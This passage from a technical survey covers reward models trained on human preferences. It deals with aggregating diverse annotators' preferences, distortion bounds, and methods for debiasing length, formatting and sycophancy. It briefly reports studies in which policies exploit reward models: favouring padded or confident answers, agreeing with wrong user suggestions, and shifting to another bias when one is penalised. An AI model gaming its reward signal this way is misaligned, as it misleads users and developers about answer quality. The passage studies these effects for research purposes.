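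If the win share rose linearly with the gap, the average win share would reveal the average gap. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang describe an earlier voting model with this property. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1, and the person votes for each option with probability equal to their utility for it. The number of votes an option gets is then an unbiased estimator of its total utility. Annotators may not choose this way, however.

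### How general the problem is

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot always reveal a population's average preference when annotators always pick the response they prefer. For any method that outputs one set of scores, there is some population for which the scores order the responses differently from their average rewards, even with unlimited anonymous choices on every pair. Without random errors, choices contain no direct information about strength of preference, since a person picks the same response whether they like it slightly more or vastly more.

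Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to Bradley-Terry choices. Shirali and colleagues then proved it for any continuous relationship between reward gaps and choice probabilities, even when there are only two responses and two types of user. Halpern and colleagues make an exception for a linear relationship, which is possible only if reward gaps are bounded, because a probability can't exceed 1.

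Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ordinary training still ranks responses correctly by average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The share of comparisons that one response wins against another then depends only on the difference between their average rewards, and rises with it.

This condition is demanding. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so people's gaps on any pair must be distributed symmetrically around the average. Population 2 doesn't meet this condition, because most people's gaps are 2.3 above the average and a minority's are 7.0 below it.

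Even with a symmetric spread, training can get the size of the gap wrong. If the gap is +6.62 for half of a population and −1.38 for the other half, L again wins 60% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Training would correctly rank L higher, but the average gap is +2.62, more than six times what training would output.

### How much average benefit a developer can lose

To measure the possible loss, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A person picks x over y with probability

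σ(η(u(x) − u(y))),

where η measures how reliably people choose. It is the log odds that someone picks a response worth 1 to them over a response worth 0. If they do so 99% of the time, η is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60.

The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect. When there are many responses and each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

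(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and η, so it measures how much the curve bends over the range of possible gaps. Bradley-Terry fitting has a higher distortion than this ratio when there are at least three responses, but never more than the square of the ratio, provided there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

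| How often people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Bradley-Terry fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse because random errors show how strong a preference is. People who make many errors are more likely to choose the option they like less when the difference between the options is small, whereas highly reliable people pick their favorite almost every time, whether the difference is moderate or large.

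The proof uses one response, a, that is better on average than many others but can't be distinguished from them by comparisons. Let η be 4.60. About 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from a and nothing from any other response, while everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from each other response. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, so no one can tell from the data which response is a. Yet a's average utility is 0.0229, which is 2.34 times the others' 0.0098.

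Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy toward a maximal lottery, achieves the lowest possible distortion. This guarantee also holds when the policy must stay within a fixed distance of its starting point, with distortion measured against the best policy within that limit.

Bradley-Terry fitting can do much worse with such a limit. Suppose 95% of people get a utility of 1 from response c, 0.22 from a and 0 from b, while the other 5% get 1 from b and 0 from the others. The average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.05 for b. But b beats c in 5.9% of comparisons and a beats c in 5.1%, because the few people who like b pick it almost every time. If c appears in the data 100 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c dominate the fit and b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the policy can switch to c. But if the policy almost never produces c at the start and has to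 stay close to its starting point, training shifts it toward b, even though a's average utility is about four times as high.

In examples of this kind, the distortion of Bradley-Terry fitting can grow exponentially with η. It has no upper bound if the developer can set arbitrarily how often each pair of responses is chosen. These are worst cases and don't measure how much real populations lose.

### A score that contradicts everyone

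A reward model can also rank one response below another even though everyone prefers the first, because one set of parameters has to produce every score. Halpern and colleagues credit this theorem to a 2024 paper by Luise Ge and others, who proved it for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. The theorem covers a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss, and later work extended it to richer reward models.

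For example, suppose responses differ in detail and informality. For 80% of annotators, each unit of detail is worth +3 and each unit of informality −1. For the other 20%, detail is worth −1 and informality +1. Everyone picks the response they prefer. Almost all the training pairs differ by one unit of a single feature. When that feature is detail, 80% of annotators pick the more detailed response, and when it is informality, 20% pick the more informal one. The fitted weights are therefore log(0.80/0.20) = +1.386 for detail and −1.386 for informality.

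If one response has one more unit of detail and two more units of informality than another, the first group gains 3 − 2 = 1 from the difference and the second gains −1 + 2 = 1, so everyone prefers the more detailed, informal response. But the model scores that response 1.386 − 2 × 1.386 = −1.386 relative to the other and predicts that only 20% of people would pick it.

The model has learned how many people like each feature, but not how much they like it. Different weights could rank this pair correctly, but they would make predictions worse for the many pairs that differ in one feature. Adding unanimous comparisons like this one would fix the error once they made up about 5% of the data. Below that, the common pairs outweigh them. Real reward models learn their own features and are much more flexible, so we can't infer from the theorem how often they contradict a unanimous population.

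### Asking each person twice

Recording which answers came from the same person can reveal differences between people that don't show up in anonymous choices. Suppose everyone compares L with S twice and makes independent random errors each time.

| | L both times | One of each | S both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Population 2 | 48% | 24% | 28% |

The developer can now tell the two populations apart, because people in population 2 are more consistent. Shirali and colleagues use paired answers of this kind to estimate how much people's gaps vary, then adjust direct preference optimization for the variation. The adjustment is an approximation that works best when gaps don't vary too much. The only information it needs about annotators is which answers came from the same person.

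A developer who knows what types of user exist can use comparisons to find the average gap exactly. Suppose the types are equally common, everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one person of each type compares L with S. Dividing the probability that they all pick L by the probability that they all pick S gives exp(g₁ + … + gₙ), where g₁ to gₙ are the gaps of the n types. The logarithm of this ratio, divided by n, is the average gap. For population 2, we can use panels of four people, three with gaps of +1.386 and one with −8. This gives (3 × 1.386 − 8)/4 = −0.960, which matches the population's average gap.

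However, fewer than one such panel in 100 would be unanimous, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no consistent loss of the kind they study, which trains the policy directly, can use the split panels. In their test with three invented types, training a reward model on unanimous panels raised its agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% of pairs. A developer could use all the data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this costs more.

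One comparison per person can be enough if we assume more about preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of features and each person as a list of weights, so that a person's reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. It also assumes that each person's squared weights add up to 1, and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. Under these conditions, one comparison from each of many people reveals the average weights, and therefore the response with the highest average reward.

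This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the equal-length assumption supplies the missing information. Someone who cares little about the difference between L and S must care more about something else, and other questions will reveal what it is.

One comparison per person still doesn't reveal how unequal the benefits are. Suppose that in one population, half the people want responses as formal as possible and half want them as informal as possible. In another, half want responses as long as possible and half want them as short as possible. Every comparison splits both populations evenly, so the answers can't distinguish them. With two comparisons per person, the developer can see which answers come from the same person, and Ge and colleagues prove that this identifies the whole distribution of weights. A single graded comparison per person can also identify the distribution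 if it records whether the preference exceeds a fixed strength. Developers who discard the grades before training lose this information.

### Best-of-three questions

Another option is to show each person three responses and ask which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a model in which people's rewards for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. The rewards can be correlated, so someone who likes one response may be more likely to like another. The paper proves that pairwise choices can't reveal these correlations.

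Counting the unknowns for three responses shows why. Two are the independent gaps between average rewards, and three describe how much people's gaps vary, one for each pair. The unit of reward is arbitrary, so we can fix one of these five numbers, which leaves four unknowns. Pairwise comparisons supply only three win shares. A best-of-three question adds two independent numbers, because the shares of people choosing each response must add up to 1. According to Halpern and colleagues, answers to such questions are enough to identify essentially everything in a model of this kind under suitable conditions.

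The normal distribution is symmetric, so this model excludes populations like population 2. Under this model, pairwise choices reveal which response has the higher average reward, and the third option helps establish by how much.

### How long people take to answer

Response times can help reveal the average preference even when each person is anonymous and answers only once. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person's accumulated evidence moves randomly but drifts toward the response they prefer at speed v, which is their utility difference between the two responses. They answer when the evidence reaches b or −b. If we ignore the time, the person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2bv.

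People answer faster when their preference is stronger. With b = 1, people in population 1 take 0.99 units of time on average. In population 2, the majority take 0.87 and the minority who strongly prefer S take 0.25. A developer who saw many quick choices of S would have evidence that some people strongly prefer it.

If b is known, Echenique and colleagues have an exactly unbiased estimator of the average drift, whatever the distribution of preferences. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. If b is unknown but the same for everyone, they estimate it from the response times, relying mostly on the fastest answers. Their estimate of the average drift is then consistent, provided that drifts are bounded or very large ones are sufficiently rare.

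They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later, and compared its estimates with an average of preferences fitted separately to each person. Estimates from choices alone leveled off at a similarity of about 0.993, where 1 means that two sets of preferences point in exactly the same direction. Estimates that used response times reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices. Response times improved the estimates only slightly because choices alone already did well.

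Chatbot responses would be a harder test. Annotators may spend most of their time reading, and L takes longer to read than S. An annotator who stops to check a fact will look undecided, even if the check settles the matter. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for time not spent deciding and for boundaries that differ between people, and they acknowledge that caution may vary. They also note that standard preference datasets don't record response times, although these would be easy to record.

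### How many repeated comparisons are enough

A developer might instead ask the same person about the same pair repeatedly. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many answers this takes. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same known η, and that a person's repeated answers are independent. If the smallest difference in average utility between two options is Δ, the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), and the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ².

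The obvious method is to estimate each person's gap within the allowed range and then average the estimates. This requires at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeated comparisons per person, because estimates for people at the edge of the range can err only inward.

One of the better methods replaces each person's estimated log odds with a difference of two sums. If the person picks L in w of d comparisons, the estimate is

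(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − w)),

where a sum with no terms counts as 0. Its expected value equals the first d terms of an infinite series for the true log odds, so the bias is whatever the remaining terms add up to. For fixed η, that remainder shrinks exponentially as d grows.

Exponential shrinkage can still be slow. In population 2, the average estimate is +0.29 with 10 repeats per person and doesn't become negative until there are 36. A gap of −8 requires an η of at least 8, and people with a gap that large make so few errors that it takes many answers to measure how strongly they feel.

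Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on the logarithmic growth. The probability of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial of degree d in the person's chance of picking L, but the log odds are not a polynomial. Two populations can therefore produce identical data from d answers per person and still have average gaps with opposite signs, although those gaps shrink toward zero as d increases. Another of their methods stops at random, so most people answer only a few times. In one set of simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per person on average, but it needs a few people to answer many more.

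Independence is the least realistic assumption here. Someone who sees L and S for the tenth time will probably remember the previous answer and repeat it, which would make a slight preference look overwhelming. Repeats are also scarce in existing data. Aiyer and Shao cite a public chatbot dataset with about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each, and one user's votes rarely concern the same pair.

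### Comparing one person's scale with another's

Even unlimited independent answers from identified people would not determine the average without a further assumption. Suppose the minority in population 2 are more careful than everyone else, and their gaps of −8 reflect a real difference of −0.8 with a tenth of the usual noise. They would make the same choices, but the average gap would be 0.75 × 1.386 − 0.25 × 0.8 = +0.840. The average depends on how one person's unit of reward compares with another's, which choices between responses don't reveal.

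Each method above assumes a common unit for comparing people's preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, like Aiyer and Shao, put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same η. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same length. Echenique and colleagues give everyone the same boundary and the same amount of random noise in their evidence, so a person whose evidence is actually less noisy will seem to care more. Response times provide a second measurement of intensity, but they don't remove the need for a common unit.

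Critics doubt that different people's satisfaction can be measured in a common unit. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so anyone who adds them up is making a value judgment. A 0-to-1 scale, for example, can give a student who needs financial aid and a student who is mildly bored by reading about it the same maximum stake in the answer. Shirali and colleagues, who favor the average as a training target, accept that people may not have reward functions. They regard the trained policy as a practical tool rather than a representation of a population's interests.

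Defenders reply that we compare people's interests all the time, for example when we give the last seat on a bus to the person who can barely stand. John Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in other people's positions, relying on the similarity of human psychology. Echenique and colleagues cite 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which traces Arrow's impossibility theorem to the assumption that utilities are only rankings and can't be compared between people. Allowing some comparison makes rules such as averaging available again.

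Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that we could accept a range of exchange rates between people's units and trust only the conclusions that hold throughout it. In population 2, S has a higher average reward than L as long as a unit for the minority is worth more than 0.52 of a unit for the majority. A developer who is confident of that can rank S above L without knowing the exact rate, though the correct gap between their average rewards would remain uncertain.

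## What each debiasing method corrects toward

Developers who debias a reward model usually say which error they want to remove but seldom say which scores would be correct. We can often work out what a method corrects toward by asking which scores it would leave unchanged. For example, the sycophancy penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed corrects toward the starting policy's rate of agreement, regardless of what people prefer. Several other methods also correct toward something other than their stated aim.

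### The score if only one feature changed

Many debiasing methods target a named feature, such as length, formatting or flattery. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give this approach a causal definition. They ask what the rewards would be if both responses were equal in the unwanted features. Write r(x, m) for the reward of response x when the part of the network that carries those features is in state m. An ordinary reward model compares

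r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)),

where each response sets its own m. This is the total effect of switching from one response to the other. The debiased comparison holds m at the same value, m*, for both:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

Under one definition, a reward model is unbiased if it gives equal scores to two responses that differ only in the unwanted features. Statisticians would say that the controlled direct effect of those features on the score is zero.

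L, the long agreeable answer, and S, the short correction, can still deserve different scores, because they differ in several ways at once. Suppose L's reward gap of +0.405 is the sum of +0.500 for length, +0.600 for agreeing with the user and −0.695 for the factual error. Removing the effect of length leaves −0.095, which puts S slightly ahead. Removing the effect of agreement as well leaves −0.695. The correct gap therefore depends on which features the researchers list as biases. Shinoda and colleagues listed length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They didn't list agreement with the user, so their method isn't designed to reduce the +0.600.

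To apply the definition, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each feature across 500 benchmark examples. When the model scores a new response, they set those neurons to their median values. The edit affects fewer than 2% of the neurons and requires no retraining. It assumes that these neurons carry the unwanted features and little else.

### Switching off the signals for formatting

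Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, test for formatting bias more directly, using pairs of responses that differ only in formatting. They had a language model write 500 responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and then remove the formatting without changing the words. The format gap is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two versions, and they aim to bring it close to zero.

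Sun and colleagues then looked inside the reward model for the signals behind the gap. A reward model's neurons tend to mix many kinds of information, so switching off the ones that respond to formatting can damage its other judgments. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can often recognize what a feature responds to. Sun and colleagues used existing dictionaries made for the language model on which the reward models were built.

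For each feature, they measured how much more active it was on the formatted version of a response than on the plain one. They favored features with a large average difference that varied little from pair to pair, and selected the top ten. When the reward model scores a new response, they set those ten features to zero, convert the rest back into ordinary activity and pass the result to the next layer. They edited only the first ten layers, because the dictionaries reproduced the reward model's activity poorly in later layers. The features most closely tied to formatting were mainly in the second, third and fourth layers.

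They tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark that gives a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in Hard pairs. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both. Across six reward models, the edit raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 7.3 percentage points on average and left overall accuracy about the same.

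*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method as causal, but the method doesn't use matched pairs. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one, which the paper calls causal. An extra component learns to predict annotators' choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. Information that predicts choices therefore moves out of the non-causal part. A further penalty limits unnecessary information in the causal part.

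Yang and colleagues intend the non-causal part to hold features such as length and sycophancy, but the training objective doesn't define length as irrelevant. If annotators pick long answers because they are long, then length is a cause of their choices and helps predict them, so training favors keeping it in the causal part. The method implicitly corrects toward the annotators' choices, predicted from as little information as possible. This can remove cues that a reward model picked up by accident, and Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy in their tests. However, it may not remove a preference that annotators really have.

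### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once we know a response's other features. They acknowledge that preference data can't fully determine which features are spurious. In practice, researchers declare a feature spurious by choosing to remove it.

That declaration is fairly easy to defend for exclamation marks. It is harder to defend for headings, which help people find their way through long instructions, and harder still for length, because longer answers often contain more of what people want. Suppose an extra 100 words usually adds useful detail worth 0.5 on the reward scale, and annotators' liking for length itself adds another 0.2. If one answer is 200 words longer than another, the average reward gap is 1.4, of which 1.0 reflects useful detail.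 A method that subtracts the whole trend between length and reward reduces that average gap to 0. By the causal definition the correct gap is 1.0, so the debiased model is now biased against the longer answer by 1.0.

To separate the two effects, a developer needs answers that differ in length but not in content, and these can be rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that complete answers are seldom succinct. If completeness and length always occur together in the data, a developer can't tell which of them people like, even with more comparisons. A developer can break this link by rewriting answers, but padding an answer without adding content also tends to make it repetitive, which people may dislike regardless of length. The right correction may also vary with the task, since people want a summary to be more concise than a story.

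Shinoda and colleagues compared their neuron edit with an existing method that estimates the trend between length and reward and subtracts it. Their experiments show the danger of subtracting too much. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | None | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | Subtract length trend | 69.5% | 67.0% |
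| GRM, 2 billion parameters | Edit neurons | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | Subtract length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion parameters | Edit neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Subtracting the trend nearly eliminated GRM's style preference but gave FsfairX a strong preference for plain answers. Shinoda and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy on Easy pairs as a drawback, and present the neuron edit as a way to avoid it. By their own causal definition, though, some of that accuracy was part of the bias, because it came from favoring the richer style. The neuron edit preserves accuracy on Easy pairs largely because it changes so little, and the difference in accuracy between Easy and Hard pairs remains about 40 points for both models.

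Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, correct toward the benchmark's own standard, which is that responses should be judged on correctness and not style. They aim to lower accuracy on Easy pairs and raise it on Hard ones. They estimate how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's benchmark results, solve for the weights that should produce the change they want, and retrain. In their main experiment, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs. This narrowed the gap from 45 points to 17 and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

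This correction also made the model worse at judging responses to safety-related prompts that an assistant should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs, then set separate targets for each subject area. The new targets raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on another benchmark by 4.3 points, whereas the simpler targets lowered it by 1.4. A developer who uses this method has to choose a benchmark and accept its designers' view of a good answer, even in cases the benchmark doesn't cover.

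### Whether removing one bias moves the error elsewhere

Correcting a bias can leave a model with the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including four recent ones with strong benchmark results. For each school mathematics problem, they generated an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

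An older reward model favored padded answers. Several newer models were more likely to prefer an incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to discourage verbosity and apparently overcorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection when training against list structure moved reward models further from people's choices.

To correct the models, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average internal state for short answers from the average for padded ones, then removed the part of each new response's internal state that points in the resulting direction. This reduced the length bias whether it favored longer or shorter answers. On general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1%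 to 69.3%.

The same technique helped with a bias against expressing uncertainty. Before correction, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues define the correct ranking themselves, with a direct correct answer first, followed by an uncertain correct answer, an uncertain incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer. This standard is reasonable for factual questions, but it may not match what annotators pick.

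The technique didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues considered only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. This is a serious obstacle for feature removal, because agreement is a defect only when the user is wrong, and a single direction for agreement doesn't capture that distinction.

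A correction can also shift the error to a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four training runs at each setting. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty caused both changes, since training without it affected neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

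One likely reason for the rise in confidence is that hedging adds words. Under the largest length penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to favor confident wording. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this pattern, in which training exploits another unwanted feature after a developer suppresses the first.

The experiment's evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than its evidence that overconfidence caused the harm. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The penalty may also have removed words that the model needed to work out its answers. Lamparth and colleagues define substitution as any case where another unwanted feature changes and the true reward doesn't improve, so calling a result substitution doesn't establish that one change caused the other. Sycophancy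 didn't change significantly, and the experiment used only one policy model and one reward model.

In their second experiment, they applied an existing length calibration to five reward models, which reduced the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, on one set of prompts the four strongest reward models now favored shorter responses, and for three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before. Correlation across prompts can be a misleading test of a correction because the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant.

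Lamparth and colleagues also prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. They construct four starting policies that lead to different outcomes with the same reward model, correction and test data, because a trained policy produces its own responses, which may be unlike those in the test set. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer has to compare responses from policies trained with and without the correction, and measure the other unwanted features as well as the one the correction targets.

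None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all this evidence, but that doesn't mean the corrections failed. Twelve reported that the resulting policy improved but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods.

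### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Another family of methods starts with labels that the developer trusts and doesn't name any unwanted features. Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer may collect a few and have an AI judge label many more pairs. Prediction-powered methods use the pairs that both have labeled to estimate and correct the judge's errors. With n human-labeled pairs and N pairs labeled only by the AI judge, the training loss is

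human loss on the n pairs + λ × (AI loss on the N pairs − AI loss on the n pairs),

where the AI loss uses the judge's labels. If both sets of pairs come from the same source, the expression in parentheses averages zero, so adding it doesn't bias the loss. It can reduce the variance, because the judge's labels on the larger set show how the small set happens to differ from it.

Suppose the AI judge picks the longer answer in 75% of 10,000 pairs. On a further 200 pairs, it picks the longer answer 74% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge seems to favor length 14 percentage points more than people do. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate of how often people would pick the longer answer in the population of pairs is therefore 75 − 14 = 61%.

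Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that unbiased corrections of this kind usually have a minimum variance that depends on the number of human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds. Their method accepts some bias to get below that minimum. In the simplest case, where AI labels are unlimited and the judge's choices tell us nothing about how people deviate from their average, it estimates a win share as

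a × human share + (1 − a) × AI share.

If B is the judge's bias and S is the variance of a single human label, the estimate has a bias of (1 − a)B. The value of a that gives the lowest average squared error is

a = B² / (B² + S/n).

With a true share of 0.60, the variance of a single human label, S, is 0.24. If the judge is off by 15 percentage points and the developer has 50 human labels, the best weight on those labels, a, is 0.82. The remaining bias is 2.6 points, and the average squared error falls to 0.0040, from 0.0048 with the human labels alone. If the judge is off by only 2 points, the best a is 0.08, so the estimate almost copies the judge. The human labels are still the reference, because a approaches 1 as their number grows, but when they are scarce the method is designed to correct only part of the way toward them.

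Frankel and colleagues don't know B in advance, so their program adjusts the weights during training. In one test, they kept 1% of the original labels in a preference dataset and randomly flipped 20% of the rest to imitate an unreliable judge. Their reward model correctly predicted 77% of held-out choices, versus 70% for the best competing method and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Random flips don't favor any kind of answer, so they also tried smaller reward models as judges, this time keeping 5% of the original labels. With a judge that agreed with people 82% of the time, their accuracy was 76%, versus 72% for the best competing method.

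Accuracy was still 71% when the judge agreed with people only half the time, compared with 66% for trusted labels alone. Labels from a judge no better than chance contain no information about which response people prefer, so some of the improvement must have another source. Random labels may keep the model from fitting a small dataset too closely. The results support the method for predicting choices, but they don't show that all of the gain comes from information in the judge's labels.

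Such methods can also correct in the wrong direction if the developer wants to match reflective preferences. Suppose an AI judge checks facts carefully and picks L in only 35% of comparisons, just as the annotators would on reflection. The annotators actually pick L 60% of the time because many miss the error. A prediction-powered correction treats the 25-point difference as the judge's bias and moves the estimate to 60%. To avoid this, the developer could collect the trusted labels only from people who have checked the facts.

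### What doubly robust estimation protects against

A doubly robust estimator relies on two models and remains consistent if either of them is correct. One version uses the loss above with λ = N/(N + n). Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to ordinary preference data. They first train an auxiliary model to predict annotators' choices. It can be more flexible than a reward model and needn't give each response a single score. They then train the reward model with the loss

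ordinary loss − auxiliary loss on the same pairs + auxiliary loss on new pairs.

The auxiliary loss averages over both possible choices, weighted by the auxiliary model's probabilities. The policy that generated the original responses also generates the new pairs. If the developer knows that policy, the last two terms have the same average and cancel, even when the auxiliary model is wrong. If the developer is mistaken about the policy but the auxiliary model is right, the first two terms have the same average for any reward model, and training relies on correct predictions for the new pairs.

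The doubly robust version improves the precision of the estimate, but it provides less protection than the word "robust" can suggest. Its guarantee applies when a single score per response can explain people's choices. When it can't, Ye and colleagues define the target as the reward model in the chosen class that best fits the choices. For example, when preferences run in a symmetrical circle, the doubly robust version gives every response the same score, just as ordinary training does.

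That can still be valuable. In tests on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, responses from policies trained this way beat those from standard methods in 77 to 81% of comparisons. But the method corrects toward the best fit to the annotators' choices, so it doesn't help if they were the wrong people to ask or missed a factual error. For L and S, its target is still +0.405.

### Correcting for who responds and when

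Users leave evidence of their preferences without labeling anything, for example when they copy an answer. This evidence is cheap but incomplete, because many satisfied users do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

copy = likes the answer × acts on it,

where each variable is 0 or 1. An answer that nobody copied may have pleased a user who had no use for a copy, or displeased one who would have copied a better answer.

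Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and half of them copy it, while 80% like a conversational answer and only 5% of them copy it. The copy rates are then 30% and 4%. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as disliked will conclude that people strongly prefer the factual answer. Dividing each copy rate by the propensity of users who like the answer to copy it, 0.50 or 0.05, recovers the shares who like each answer, 60% and 80%.

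Wang and colleagues jointly estimate the chance of liking and the propensity to act. With the figures above, the probability that a user liked an uncopied conversational answer is (0.80 × 0.95)/0.96 = 79%, so the reward model is trained on it as a mostly positive example. For an uncopied factual answer, the probability is 43%. They prove that the training loss is unbiased if these estimated probabilities are correct.

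But this condition assumes most of what the developer needs to find out. A copy rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 5% of those copy it, or that 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. The developer observes only the product of the two rates. Swapping the estimates of liking and acting just swaps the two estimators' training objectives, so the method needs other information to determine which estimate is which, such as knowledge that propensity depends only on the type of task, or a sample of users who say whether they liked the answer.

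The experiments don't resolve this problem for real users. Wang and colleagues started with three datasets of explicit ratings, simulated which satisfied users would act, and checked the results against the original ratings. They assumed in the simulation that only satisfied users copy, but in practice someone may copy a bad answer to complain about it or correct it. Even if the method works perfectly, it corrects toward what logged users liked at the time, so a user who copied L without noticing the mistake counts as satisfied.

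Demographic weighting corrects for who responds, using the target population's choices as its reference. It assumes that annotators are typical of their groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case in which a panel that looks representative overall isn't enough. In their example, medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers.

Suppose experts are 10% of a panel and 10% of the target population, but write 90% of the niche medical questions and rate the answers to their own questions. If 80% of experts and 30% of other people prefer the technical answer, it wins 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 75% of the recorded comparisons on those questions. In the whole population it would win only 35%. Weighting the panel as a whole to match the population would not correct this difference, because every weight would be 1. The developer would have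 to weight the raters separately for each kind of question, or assign questions to raters at random.

Whether the developer should correct this difference depends on the target population. 75% is too high if the reward model is meant to represent everyone, but it is right if the model is meant to represent the people who ask each question, and correcting it would then introduce a bias. Besides weighting people, developers can weight responses, as Procaccia and colleagues do for near-duplicates.

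### Reporting disagreement

The methods so far output one score per response. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, estimates a distribution of scores instead. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s brings a response's win shares closer to 50% against every opponent.

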